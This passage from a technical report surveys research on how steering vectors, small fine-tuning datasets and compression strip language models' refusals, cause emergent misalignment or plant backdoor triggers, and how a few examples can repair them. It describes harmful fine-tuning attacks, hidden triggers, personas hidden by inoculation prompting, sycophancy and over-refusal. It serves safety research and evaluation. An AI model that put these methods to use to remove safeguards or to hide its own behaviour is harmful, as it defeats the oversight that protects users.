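| Ordinary steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Overlap with the refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Some combinations were much worse than the averages. In the worst one for Llama, ordinary steering raised the rate from under 5% to 51.2%. Removing the standard overlap made no difference, but the learned correction brought the rate down to 8.3%. The correction also remained effective against three kinds of attack that were not used to train it.

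These results suggest that most of the loss of safety comes from a part of the vector that contributes little to steering the intended behaviour. That is encouraging, but the experiment covered only three behaviours, which Li and Kasneci chose because they were the easiest to steer. The correction also needs its own small dataset of harmful, harmless and behaviour-related prompts, which adds another calibration step to check.

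### Side effects on quality and style

Most people who want to change a model's behaviour could ask for the change in the prompt, so steering needs some advantage over prompting. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, which had to include given concepts in their answers, with up to 500 concepts tested. They measured the strength of the effect and 11 kinds of side effect, including losses in knowledge, mathematics, fluency and safety. No method that changes activations had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall.

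The ranking depends on how much weight each side effect gets, so they repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. The result held in more than 99% of cases when they drew the weights evenly, and in 89% to 92% when a few side effects dominated the score.

The table gives some of the results for the smaller model on English prompts. A judge model scored each quality from 0 to 2, and the figures show the average change from the unaltered model. "Adaptive steering" is a learned method that acts on every layer and varies its strength from token to token.

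| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Adaptive steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Simple difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The simple vector did badly on every measure except relevance, where it scored between the prompt and LoRA. Across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, its gain was 0.31, the same as in English, but its losses of relevance and fluency were more than twice as large, at 0.61 and 0.58.

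The concepts came from a list of features found in Gemma's activations rather than a list of values, and both models are small. A value with its own clear direction, as refusal seems to have, may be easier to steer cleanly than an arbitrary concept.

Tests of fluency or knowledge miss some subtle side effects of steering. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang et al., 2026) compared steered and unsteered answers from three models on 15 features of style and argument. Of 495 comparisons, 424 showed a statistically significant change. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the comparisons and more contradictory in 91%. Formality and the use of evidence fell more often than they rose, but the direction varied between models and behaviours.

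The increase in contradiction matters most for a report on values, because a steered model may state the intended view and then contradict it. A test that checks only the chosen answer would not detect this. Adarsh and colleagues could often undo a change in style by adding another vector for the affected feature. This restored the original score in about 78% of the cases they tried and usually kept the intended behaviour. Human readers checked 484 of the successful corrections and found no obvious defects in 74% of them. The most common defect was repetition.

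### Access, reversibility and strength

Steering differs from fine-tuning in who can do it because it requires access to a model's activations. Anyone can steer an open-weight model on their own computer, but customers of a commercial chat service normally can't steer its model unless the company offers the option. A company can steer its own model without telling users, and steering leaves no trace in the weights.

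Switching off the vector restores the original model as long as the vector is kept separate from the model's weights. An engineer can build some interventions of this kind permanently into the weights.

Researchers choose the strength, and no single value is right for every model. Adarsh and colleagues used strengths up to 2 for Llama, 3 for Gemma and 4 for Qwen, because the models tolerate different amounts. A vector published without its layer and strength therefore only partly describes the change.

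Increasing the strength of a steering vector increases its effect only up to a point. Bigelow and colleagues, who explain steering as a change in a model's prior beliefs, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards personas such as psychopathy and moral nihilism and had it choose between two answers. As the strength increased, the probability of the answer that fitted the persona followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Beyond a strength of about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others, the probability stopped following this curve, and at very high strengths the model chose at random. Because the middle of the curve is steep, a small increase in strength can change behaviour a lot, so a test at a strength of 0.5 is weak evidence about what will happen at 1.

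### Measuring and strengthening safe behaviour

The same vectors can measure a model's tendencies without changing them. A monitor projects the current activations a onto the vector:

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖

In the two-number example, the average prompt that shows uncertainty, (5, 2), scores about 3.1, and the average prompt without it, (2, 4), scores about −0.6. A developer can track these scores during a conversation or compare them before and after fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists monitoring as one of the main uses of persona vectors and also describes subtracting one to suppress an unwanted trait that fine-tuning introduced.

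The quantized models that lost their refusals had reassuring scores, so a reassuring score can't replace a test of behaviour. But an unexpected change in a score is a good reason to test further.

Steering can strengthen refusal, but it is easy to overdo, as the yoga example shows. A developer who tries it should raise the strength gradually and measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests at each step. The best setting is the lowest one that gives the needed protection. A written instruction that works as well is probably the better choice, because it is easier to inspect and tends to do less damage.

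Anyone who releases or approves a steered model should run the full refusal test with the vector switched on, at the strength users will get, even if the vector has nothing to do with safety. If users can adjust the strength, the test should cover both ends of the range, including negative values. The prompts should include several languages, different system instructions and attempts to get around refusals, because the largest failures appeared under these conditions. The developer should also record the contrasting prompts, the layer and the strength, so that another team with the original model can recompute the vector and check how closely it overlaps with refusal.

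## Why so few examples are enough

Fifty or a hundred examples can undo most of a model's safety training. They are too few to teach the model much, so they must mainly change how it uses what it already knows. Researchers disagree about exactly what changes.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, so an answer that begins "I cannot" will almost certainly continue as a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment training mostly changes the probabilities of these opening tokens, a pattern they call shallow alignment. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

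Researchers tested how much the opening of an answer matters by forcing two base models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Base model | No forced opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

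The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so alignment training can make a model look safe just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely. Little in that training pushes the model to change further. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what it would write after one.

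Two measurements suggest that real chat models have this weakness. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions on harmful answers and found that the next-token probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. When they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

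Shallow alignment also explains why fine-tuning works so quickly. Training pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and for a chat model those are the opening tokens of a harmful answer. The first updates therefore mostly change the probabilities of these opening tokens, as safety training did. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The best causal evidence is that limiting how far fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first few tokens helped alignment survive fine-tuning attacks.

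Some training methods produce shallower alignment than others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that presents the examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, averaged over three models.

The model's recognition of harm doesn't seem to be shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the activations there. The later the marker appeared in the answer, the more clearly the activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones. A model can apparently detect that its answer is harmful and still continue writing it.

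### The link between recognising harm and refusing

Guo and colleagues build on this distinction in their work on "safety routing". They argue that alignment training links refusal to a model's existing ability to recognize harmful requests, and that fine-tuning breaks the link but leaves the ability intact.

Researchers compared a Llama model before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. They converted each layer's activations into word predictions, as if that layer were the last. Before fine-tuning, words that begin a refusal became more likely in the late layers than words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal words still became more likely from layer to layer, but the compliant words rose earlier and ended up more likely than the refusal words.

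The team then copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, which is expected because those activations almost completely determine the next word. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying their activations restored less of the preference, which means that the fine-tuned model's later layers were still turning refusal into compliance.

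A third measurement agrees with the first two. The researchers estimated how sharply the model's refusals would respond to small changes in each layer's weights. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity was 11.2 times as high after the harmless fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 times for a model trained on science questions. All this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so larger models may work differently.

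### A safety signal with few dimensions

Another explanation is that the weights have to move in only a few directions. A training example's gradient gives the direction of change in the weights that most quickly makes the desired answer more likely. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient for refusing a harmful request and split it into simple patterns, ranked by strength. In four models, the top 20 patterns accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size, even though a weight matrix in these models allows thousands of them.

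Different refusals also produced similar gradients. The main directions for a single general refusal overlapped with those for a set of 256 refusals by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every refusal pushes the weights in nearly the same few directions, one example has much the same effect as hundreds. Harmful examples should work the same way in the opposite direction. The paper describes the main safety directions as nearly opposite to the harmful gradients, but doesn't report the angle between them.

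The concentration alone is weaker evidence than it seems. A gradient for one weight matrix is a sum with one simple term per token, so any short example produces a gradient with few directions, whether or not it concerns safety. Showing that safety is different requires a comparison with another skill. Using 100 examples of each kind, Guo and colleagues found that the strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. Refusals do seem more concentrated, although this could be partly because they are worded so similarly.

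Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that any of these directions are specific to safety. They studied five models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and took the strongest directions of the difference as the candidate "safety subspace". Then they fine-tuned the chat model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of the weight change in those directions.

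The directions gave better mathematics after training on mathematics, and more harmful answers after training on harmful data, than random directions that preserved as much of the change. This suggests that they are not specific to safety. When 20% of the training mixture was harmful, removing the directions lowered both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. The changes from mathematics and from harmful data also overlapped more with each other than the changes from harmful data did with those from the original alignment training.

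The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues analysed the gradients of individual refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared the total changes from whole training runs. They could both be right if refusal depends on a small number of directions that many other abilities also use. Defences that block all movement in the safety directions would then also block useful learning.

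Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety region in the activations either, which is harder to reconcile with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. But Ponkshe and colleagues' method concentrates on the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss one that strongly affects refusal while accounting for little of the total variation.

### A character learned in pretraining

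A model trained on bad car advice can suggest robbing a bank. The leading explanation is that a few examples select a character the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text is full of con artists, internet trolls and villains, and a model has to represent such characters to predict what they will write next. Alignment training makes the helpful assistant the default. Bad examples are evidence that a different character is writing, and selecting a character the model has already learned takes much less information than building a new one.

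The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who found the "toxic persona" feature. They trained the tool that finds such features on the model's activations on pretraining text, so the features probably reflect concepts the model had before it was trained on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in misaligned models and steered GPT-4o with each one. Several of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly corresponded to misaligned characters.

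Two results from reinforcement learning support this interpretation. Rewarding wrong answers made models broadly misaligned, even though the reward for each answer is only a number, which carries far less information than a written example. Some of these models also mentioned a different character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT", and did so more often than models rewarded for correct answers.

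Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how quickly such a selection could happen. Suppose the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 against the bad character, and each training example is four times as likely to come from that character as from the usual assistant. After n examples,

odds in favour of the bad character = (1 / 1,000) × 4ⁿ

| Examples | Odds in favour | Probability |
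|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.064 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 1.02 | 50.6% |
| 7 | 16.4 | 94.2% |
| 10 | 1,049 | 99.9% |

Five examples bring the odds to about even, and ten make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Most of the change happens between the third and seventh examples, so a developer who tested the model after three might see almost nothing wrong.

Bigelow and colleagues found that a formula of this kind fits real models, but for examples placed in a prompt rather than used for training. In their version,

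log odds = prior + evidence from N examples + effect of steering

The formula predicted how often Llama 3.1 8B would give answers that matched a persona, with a correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit it. But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples (N), in proportion to N raised to a power below 1. If that power were 0.5 (an invented value), the case above would need about 25 examples to reach even odds and about 100 to reach 1,000 to 1.

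Growth is slower partly because examples aren't independent. A tenth piece of reckless career advice adds little to the first nine. The calculation also has only two candidates, but for a real model, bad advice could also be consistent with a joke, a mistake or a classroom exercise. This explains why insecure code caused no misalignment on the usual questions when users had asked for it for educational purposes. A helpful assistant would also write such code on request, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

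Good examples are evidence against the bad character. If each one halves the odds of that character and each bad example quadruples them, two good examples cancel a bad one, and the odds rise only when more than a third of the data is bad. OpenAI's mixtures of good and bad answers roughly fit this pattern, since misalignment became visible only once the share of bad data was large enough.

The calculation fits training less well. Under Bayes' rule, rereading the same ten examples adds no evidence, but in the 2023 experiments, extra passes through them made GPT-3.5 Turbo far more compliant. The rule also implies near certainty after a few dozen consistent examples, but models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code still gave good answers most of the time. Training seems to move a model part of the way towards a character, by an amount that depends on the updates as well as the evidence.

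Li and colleagues, who argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, raise a further problem. If training had simply turned a model into a villain, it should act like one on every kind of prompt. In four models trained on insecure code, evil answers became less common as prompts became less like the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When the researchers instead instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, and with eight evil examples in the prompt it was +0.43. Prompting and fine-tuning therefore produce different patterns, which is a reason for caution about applying Bigelow's formula to training. A character that the model adopts only in some contexts would fit both sets of results, but this explanation would predict little unless researchers could say in advance which contexts those are.

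### Updates that bend towards safety

Harmless training often weakens refusals, even though it should barely affect them if they depend on only a few directions in the model's weights. For example, if 1,000 of a model's 8 billion directions matter for safety, a weight change in a random direction would have only about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those 1,000.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Princeton argue that training can start in a harmless direction and then curve toward a harmful one. The gradient changes as the weights change, so an update that doesn't affect safety can move the weights to a point where the next update does.

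Their argument has two steps. Close to the original model, the damage to safety is approximately

damage ≈ ½ × (λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + …)

where each x is the distance moved in one direction and each λ measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to movement in it. Only the few directions with a large λ matter much. If training starts with no movement in those directions but the gradient turns towards them at a steady rate, the distance moved grows with the square of the training time t, just as a falling object's does. Since the damage grows with the square of the distance,

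damage ∝ (t²)² = t⁴

Doubling the training would then do 16 times the damage, and tripling it would do 81 times the damage. A steady process could therefore look like a sudden collapse, and a defence that checks only whether the first update avoids the safety directions would fail.

Springer and colleagues proved the law for early training, assuming that the original model's safe behaviour is already optimal and that the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. They didn't measure this turning in a real model because it takes too much computation.

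Their experiments test a different part of the theory. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how far the final weights moved in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score mostly separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. It failed to flag 100 ordinary-looking examples that the researchers chose for their similarity to harmful data, even though training on them raised Llama 3.2 3B's average harm score from 1.11 to 3.70 on a 1-to-5 scale. With LoRA, the movement score had no clear relationship with harm. These results support the idea that movement in sensitive directions does damage, but they don't show that curvature caused the movement. A simpler possibility is that the harmful datasets pushed the weights in those directions from the start.

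The paper's claim that damage is unavoidable is too strong. After LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems, Llama's harm score was 1.10, almost the same as before. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that mathematics training made a small Qwen model safer, which can't happen if the original model is optimal.

### Where the predictions differ

The explanations could all be partly right, but they lead to different expectations.

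| Explanation | Repair | Larger models | Behaviour other than refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment or a broken link to refusal | A forced refusal opening should help without any training | No clear prediction | Should change little |
| Few-dimensional safety signal | A few refusals should be enough | Should not need more examples | Should survive only if other skills use different directions |
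| Learned character | Good examples on any subject should help | May need fewer examples if they learn characters better | Attitudes and advice should change broadly |
| Curvature | Refusal examples may help, but more harmless training could undo the repair | Depends on the curvature, which nobody has measured | Any skill with a few sensitive directions could suffer |

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a model's refusals, but it can also repair emergent misalignment. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, 100 harmless examples were enough to remove most refusals. In OpenAI's, 200 harmless examples removed the emergent misalignment caused by insecure code, even when the examples were not about alignment. These opposite effects suggest that the two problems have different mechanisms. A character explanation accounts for the second result more easily than the first, because ordinary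 helpful answers are evidence for the ordinary assistant character.

The evidence favours shallow alignment and the broken link as the explanation for lost refusals. Guo and colleagues took two Llama models that harmless fine-tuning had damaged and forced their answers to begin with a refusal phrase. The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a model whose extra safety training had used about 10,000 examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had used only 256. The phrase can't have taught either model anything about harm, so much of their ability to refuse must have survived the fine-tuning. But the difference between the two models suggests that safety training on more examples had also affected the rest of the answer, not just its opening. Repair with a single refusal example, which the next section covers, fits both this explanation and the few-dimensional one.

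There is less evidence on the effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues repaired Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights in the same number of passes, as one would expect if the number of important directions doesn't grow with the model. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily, which counts against the hope that harmless updates have more room to miss the safety directions in a bigger model. The reason may be that larger models have clearer characters to select, or just that they learn everything faster.

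The effects on other behaviour depend on what the training data contained. Lost refusals can't explain the emergent misalignment in the OpenAI model that had never learned to refuse. Harmless fine-tuning can also damage more than refusals. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples, its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0% and its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they used LoRA, both figures stayed about the same or improved. These results fit the view of Ponkshe and colleagues that safety shares its directions with other abilities, and they make a purely shallow explanation less plausible for Llama 3.1 8B.

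Someone with a damaged open-weight model can use these differences to work out what went wrong. If forcing the model to start its answers with a refusal restores most refusals, it probably still recognises harmful requests, and a small repair may be enough. If the model also gives reckless advice in reply to harmless questions, training on refusal examples alone may not fix it, and they should check its ordinary advice again after any repair.

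## Restoring safe behaviour with a few examples

Small datasets can also make a model behave better. Most datasets in this section are calibration datasets in the looser sense. A single example can restore most refusals, but a repaired model may still have problems that the usual refusal test doesn't measure.

### Eighty written answers for GPT-3

OpenAI researchers tried to adjust a model's values in this way more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison first wrote down the positions they wanted GPT-3 to take on eight sensitive subjects, such as health, injustice and terrorism. They then fine-tuned it on 80 questions, which a professional writer had answered in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as housing policy, and the other ten targeted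 subjects on which the model had done badly. They trained the largest model on the full set twice, in batches of four, for a total of 40 updates.

Human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The trained models scored higher than the originals at every size, and the largest model improved most. Scores rose moderately, for example from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism and from 2.98 to 3.40 on sexual activity. The training data contained nothing similar to 34 of the 40 test questions, so the model had generalised. On 12 of 18 ability tests, many of them arithmetic, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its original score.

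Training on 100 passages from books and encyclopedia articles reduced toxic language less than training on the values data did, so good writing alone doesn't explain the improvement. The values data also replaced some stereotypes with new ones. For instance, models trained on it typically described women with words that included "independent" but also "tomboy".

In early trials, about 60 examples seemed to be enough, but the researchers judged this by punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many examples it takes to change a model's values. Solaiman and Dennison also thought the method could in theory instil nearly any position, because GPT-3 was trained on such a wide range of text.

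### One refusal chosen from 256

GPT-3 had no safety training to restore. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues started with models that had lost theirs and tried to bring it back with one example. They collected 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories, none of them from the test sets, and had Llama 2 7B Chat write a refusal for each. A program then searched for the example that, after training, would minimise

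difference from the original model on harmful prompts + difference from the fine-tuned model on task prompts

The first term favours an example that restores refusals, and the second favours one that preserves the new skill. The selected example was a general question about getting around security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. The team trained each damaged model on it for ten passes. The table gives the attack success rates.

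| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 needed ten examples only because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many. Mistral still answered about one in six harmful requests, which is below its original rate but too high to be safe. Even a result of 0 harmful requests answered out of 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

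The repair worked about as well after training on 1,000 harmful examples as after training on 100. It also barely reduced task performance. Llama 3.1's mathematics score stayed at 84.7% when the team repaired a version trained on both mathematics and harmful examples.

The fix used only one example, but the search for it needed the original model, harmful prompts and task data. The search may not matter much, since each of the three general refusals tested on Llama 2 brought the rate to 0.3% or less. Refusals about a specific kind of harm were less reliable. The rate was 0.6% with a refusal about illegal activity but 16.4% with one about malware. Using more examples improved safety little and noticeably reduced performance on the task.

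Guo and colleagues provide independent support. In their experiments, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after 100 harmless examples had damaged a model's safety. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Their results also show that restoring a model's refusals may not restore its other abilities. One Llama model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 30.6% after full fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, and restoring its refusals raised the score by only 2.1 points. For another model, the repair lowered accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions by 10.6 points.

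### Re-aligning a misaligned model

Repairing a model with emergent misalignment requires more than restoring its refusals. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and they then trained the resulting model further on good answers. After 35 updates of four examples each, training on secure code had reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the score to 0.5%.

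On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from any field seem to suppress the model's generally bad character, while examples from the affected field do more to correct the original fault. The OpenAI team warns that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

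### Other repairs and their costs

Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on database queries raised its attack success rate from zero to 15.4%. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with seven others in this setting. Some of the methods protect the model before or during fine-tuning, and others repair it afterwards.

| Method | What it does | Attack success | Database score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
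| None | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8% |
| Vaccine | Disturbs the model during alignment training to toughen it in advance | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.1% |
| Lisa | Mixes a large safety dataset into the fine-tuning | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.6% |
| Antidote | Uses a calibration set to find harmful weights and removes them | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.1% |
| BackdoorAlign | Adds safety examples that start with a secret trigger | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.2% |
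| ConstrainedSFT | Limits changes to the first tokens of answers, with the help of extra task data | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.3% |
| DirectionAlign | Uses a calibration set to reset some weights to their original values | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9% |
| STAR-DSS | Adjusts the training token by token according to a safety signal | 0.0% | 99.0 | 45.7% |
| One refusal | Trains briefly on a single example afterwards | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8% |

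STAR-DSS matched the single refusal on safety but took about 2.5 extra hours on a graphics processor, compared with about a minute for the single refusal. The ranking might differ elsewhere, because the team that ran this comparison also invented the winning method and the damage was mild.

A patch can also work without any training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used a calibration dataset in the strict sense. They ran about 6,000 harmful and harmless prompts through an original chat model, which took one or two minutes, and computed a steering vector v for each layer. The patch then changes a weight matrix W to

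W + λv(vᵀW)

where v has length 1. This makes the part of the layer's output that points along v (1 + λ) times as large and leaves the rest alone. With λ = 0.2, the setting for small models, the part grows by 20%. An engineer can compute the patch once, attach it to any model descended from the same original, and detach it later.

Han and Takahashi tested eight public variants of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B. They gave equal weight to four scores out of 100, for refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with hacking, accepting harmless requests, and general ability. On the combined score, the Llama variants averaged 4.2 points below the original model, and the patch recovered 2.3 of those points. The patched variants scored higher than the original on refusing harmful requests, but their general ability, which had dropped by 9.5 points, barely changed. For the Qwen variants, the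 patch recovered about 36% of a 7.7-point loss, with sharper trade-offs between the four scores. The researchers don't claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it or can change the weights.

### Testing the claim of full recovery

Zhang and colleagues describe their models as fully recovered, based mainly on task scores and responses to harmful requests. They did not separately test for excessive refusal, but there are signs that it could be a problem. All three of the newer open models ended up with lower attack success rates than they had originally, and when the team applied a version of the repair too strongly to the weights directly, the model began to reject harmless requests.

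The Qwen variants lost the most in accepting harmless requests, where their average score was 20.1 points below the original model's. Their average refusal of harmful requests had not declined, so adding refusal examples would be the wrong fix. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which presents a method for repairing models without retraining, reports a similar case in which fine-tuning raised a model's refusal of harmful prompts to 100% but also raised its refusal of safe prompts from 2.8% to 15.6%.

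Researchers have studied broader attitudes even less. OpenAI's team measured them, but the one-refusal study did not, so its results don't show whether a repaired model gives sound advice when there is nothing to refuse.

The evidence on hidden triggers is mixed. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in each model and then applied the same single refusal, which did not contain the trigger. The success rate of attacks using the trigger fell from 92.7% to 0.0% for Llama 3.1 and from 82.4% to 18.2% for Mistral. These results are encouraging, although the testers knew which trigger to try.

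Dubiński and colleagues found a less complete repair. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its answers to the usual eight questions looked almost perfectly aligned. But when they told it to format its answers as code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. That is still only roughly ten answers in 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions.

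An attempt to prevent misalignment can hide it in the same way. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues tried this by training GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed into 3,000 harmless examples. The added instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When the instruction was absent at test time, seven of ten trained models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. When it was present, the rate was nearly 100%. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

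Whether a repair survives the next fine-tuning is the least certain point, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who gave models extra refusal training and then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. When the team trained all the weights, Llama 3.1 ended up less safe with 256 extra refusals than with none. Under LoRA, its attack success rate was 24.5% with the extra refusals and 2.4% without them. The extra refusals did help Qwen2.5 under LoRA, where the rate was 0.1% with them and 4.5% without. These models had not been damaged and repaired, but the results give little reason to expect a small repair to last.

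### Training that can entrench a fault

Some developers use consistency training to improve a model without writing new examples. The model answers the same question in several ways or under different wordings, and its own answers or activations then guide further training to make it more consistent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven such methods on 108 deliberately misaligned models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

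Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and cheating on tasks in 63%. But it reduced sycophancy, meaning agreement with users who are wrong, in only 25% of runs, and made it worse more often than it reduced it. Training a model to be more consistent can strengthen whatever it already does consistently. This is probably why the results differed, since the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the cheating took many forms.

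In the Llama comparison, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base models but hardly changed in chat models, so prior alignment training seems to protect against this increase. Compliance with harmful requests was a more widespread problem, with the StrongREJECT score rising in 489 of 494 runs and its average going from 0.003 to 0.113. A developer who measured only emergent misalignment could easily think that the training had made the model safer.

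### The order of a repair

1. **Look for the original weights.** Returning to them is the better choice if the training data came from an untrusted source, if general ability has fallen a lot, or if repeating the fine-tuning with better data would be cheap. A refusal repair doesn't bring back lost knowledge, and nobody can test for every possible trigger. If the change is a separate set of LoRA matrices, detaching them is enough.
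2. **Measure the damage before changing anything.** The tests should cover harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, ordinary advice and general ability, with the original model as the reference if it is available.
3. **Match the examples to the fault.** For lost refusals, start with one general refusal, or about ten. For bad advice or a bad character, use correct answers, preferably from the field that caused the problem. If the model refuses too much, don't add refusals. Correct sycophancy before any consistency training.
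4. **Stop early.** The aim is to match the original model's behaviour, unless the original was itself unsafe. If the repaired model refuses more than the original did, check immediately whether it has started to refuse harmless requests.
5. **Repeat every test from the second step.** Some prompts should imitate the format and subject of the data that did the damage, and others should include any suspected trigger. If bad behaviour returns under these conditions, go back to the original weights instead of adding more good examples.
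6. **Make the repair after all other fine-tuning.** Any later training or compression could undo it, so the final version needs the same tests again.

If the original weights are lost and the repaired model still fails, the safest course is to start again from another trusted model.

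## Testing whether open-weight safeguards survive small datasets

A developer can repair a damaged model only if it controls the copy that people use. Once an open-weight model is public, anyone can fine-tune, compress or steer their own copy, so its safeguards have to withstand calibration datasets of both kinds without further help from the developer. No known safeguard withstands unlimited fine-tuning, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A useful test of tamper resistance therefore measures how much data, computing and skill it takes to break a safeguard.

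### What the test has to specify

The claim that a model "resisted fine-tuning" means little unless the tester specifies what fine-tuning was allowed. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, a defence meant to weaken the effect of harmful training, against a limited attack and a full-strength one. The limited attack allowed at most 64 updates on data that was 2% harmful. With well-chosen settings for Booster, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 out of 1 for harmfulness after the limited attack, but at least 0.82 after the full-strength one. The first result might reassure a company that sells fine-tuning and can enforce such limits. It is little evidence that an open-weight model would resist harmful training, because anyone who has the weights can ignore those limits.

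The tester also has to search over training settings. An attack can fail because the updates were too small or the run was too short, and a real attacker would try again with different settings.

The search also needs a limit on how much ability the model can lose, such as the 10% that Hossain and colleagues normally allow. When they removed this limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%.

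Finally, the tester should report what it took to break the safeguard, including the number of distinct examples, updates and hours of computing. *DETER* (2026), which presents a way to suppress chosen knowledge during pretraining, uses a sensible method. It first finds a good learning rate for the attack, then measures how much fine-tuning the protected model needs to match an unprotected one.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

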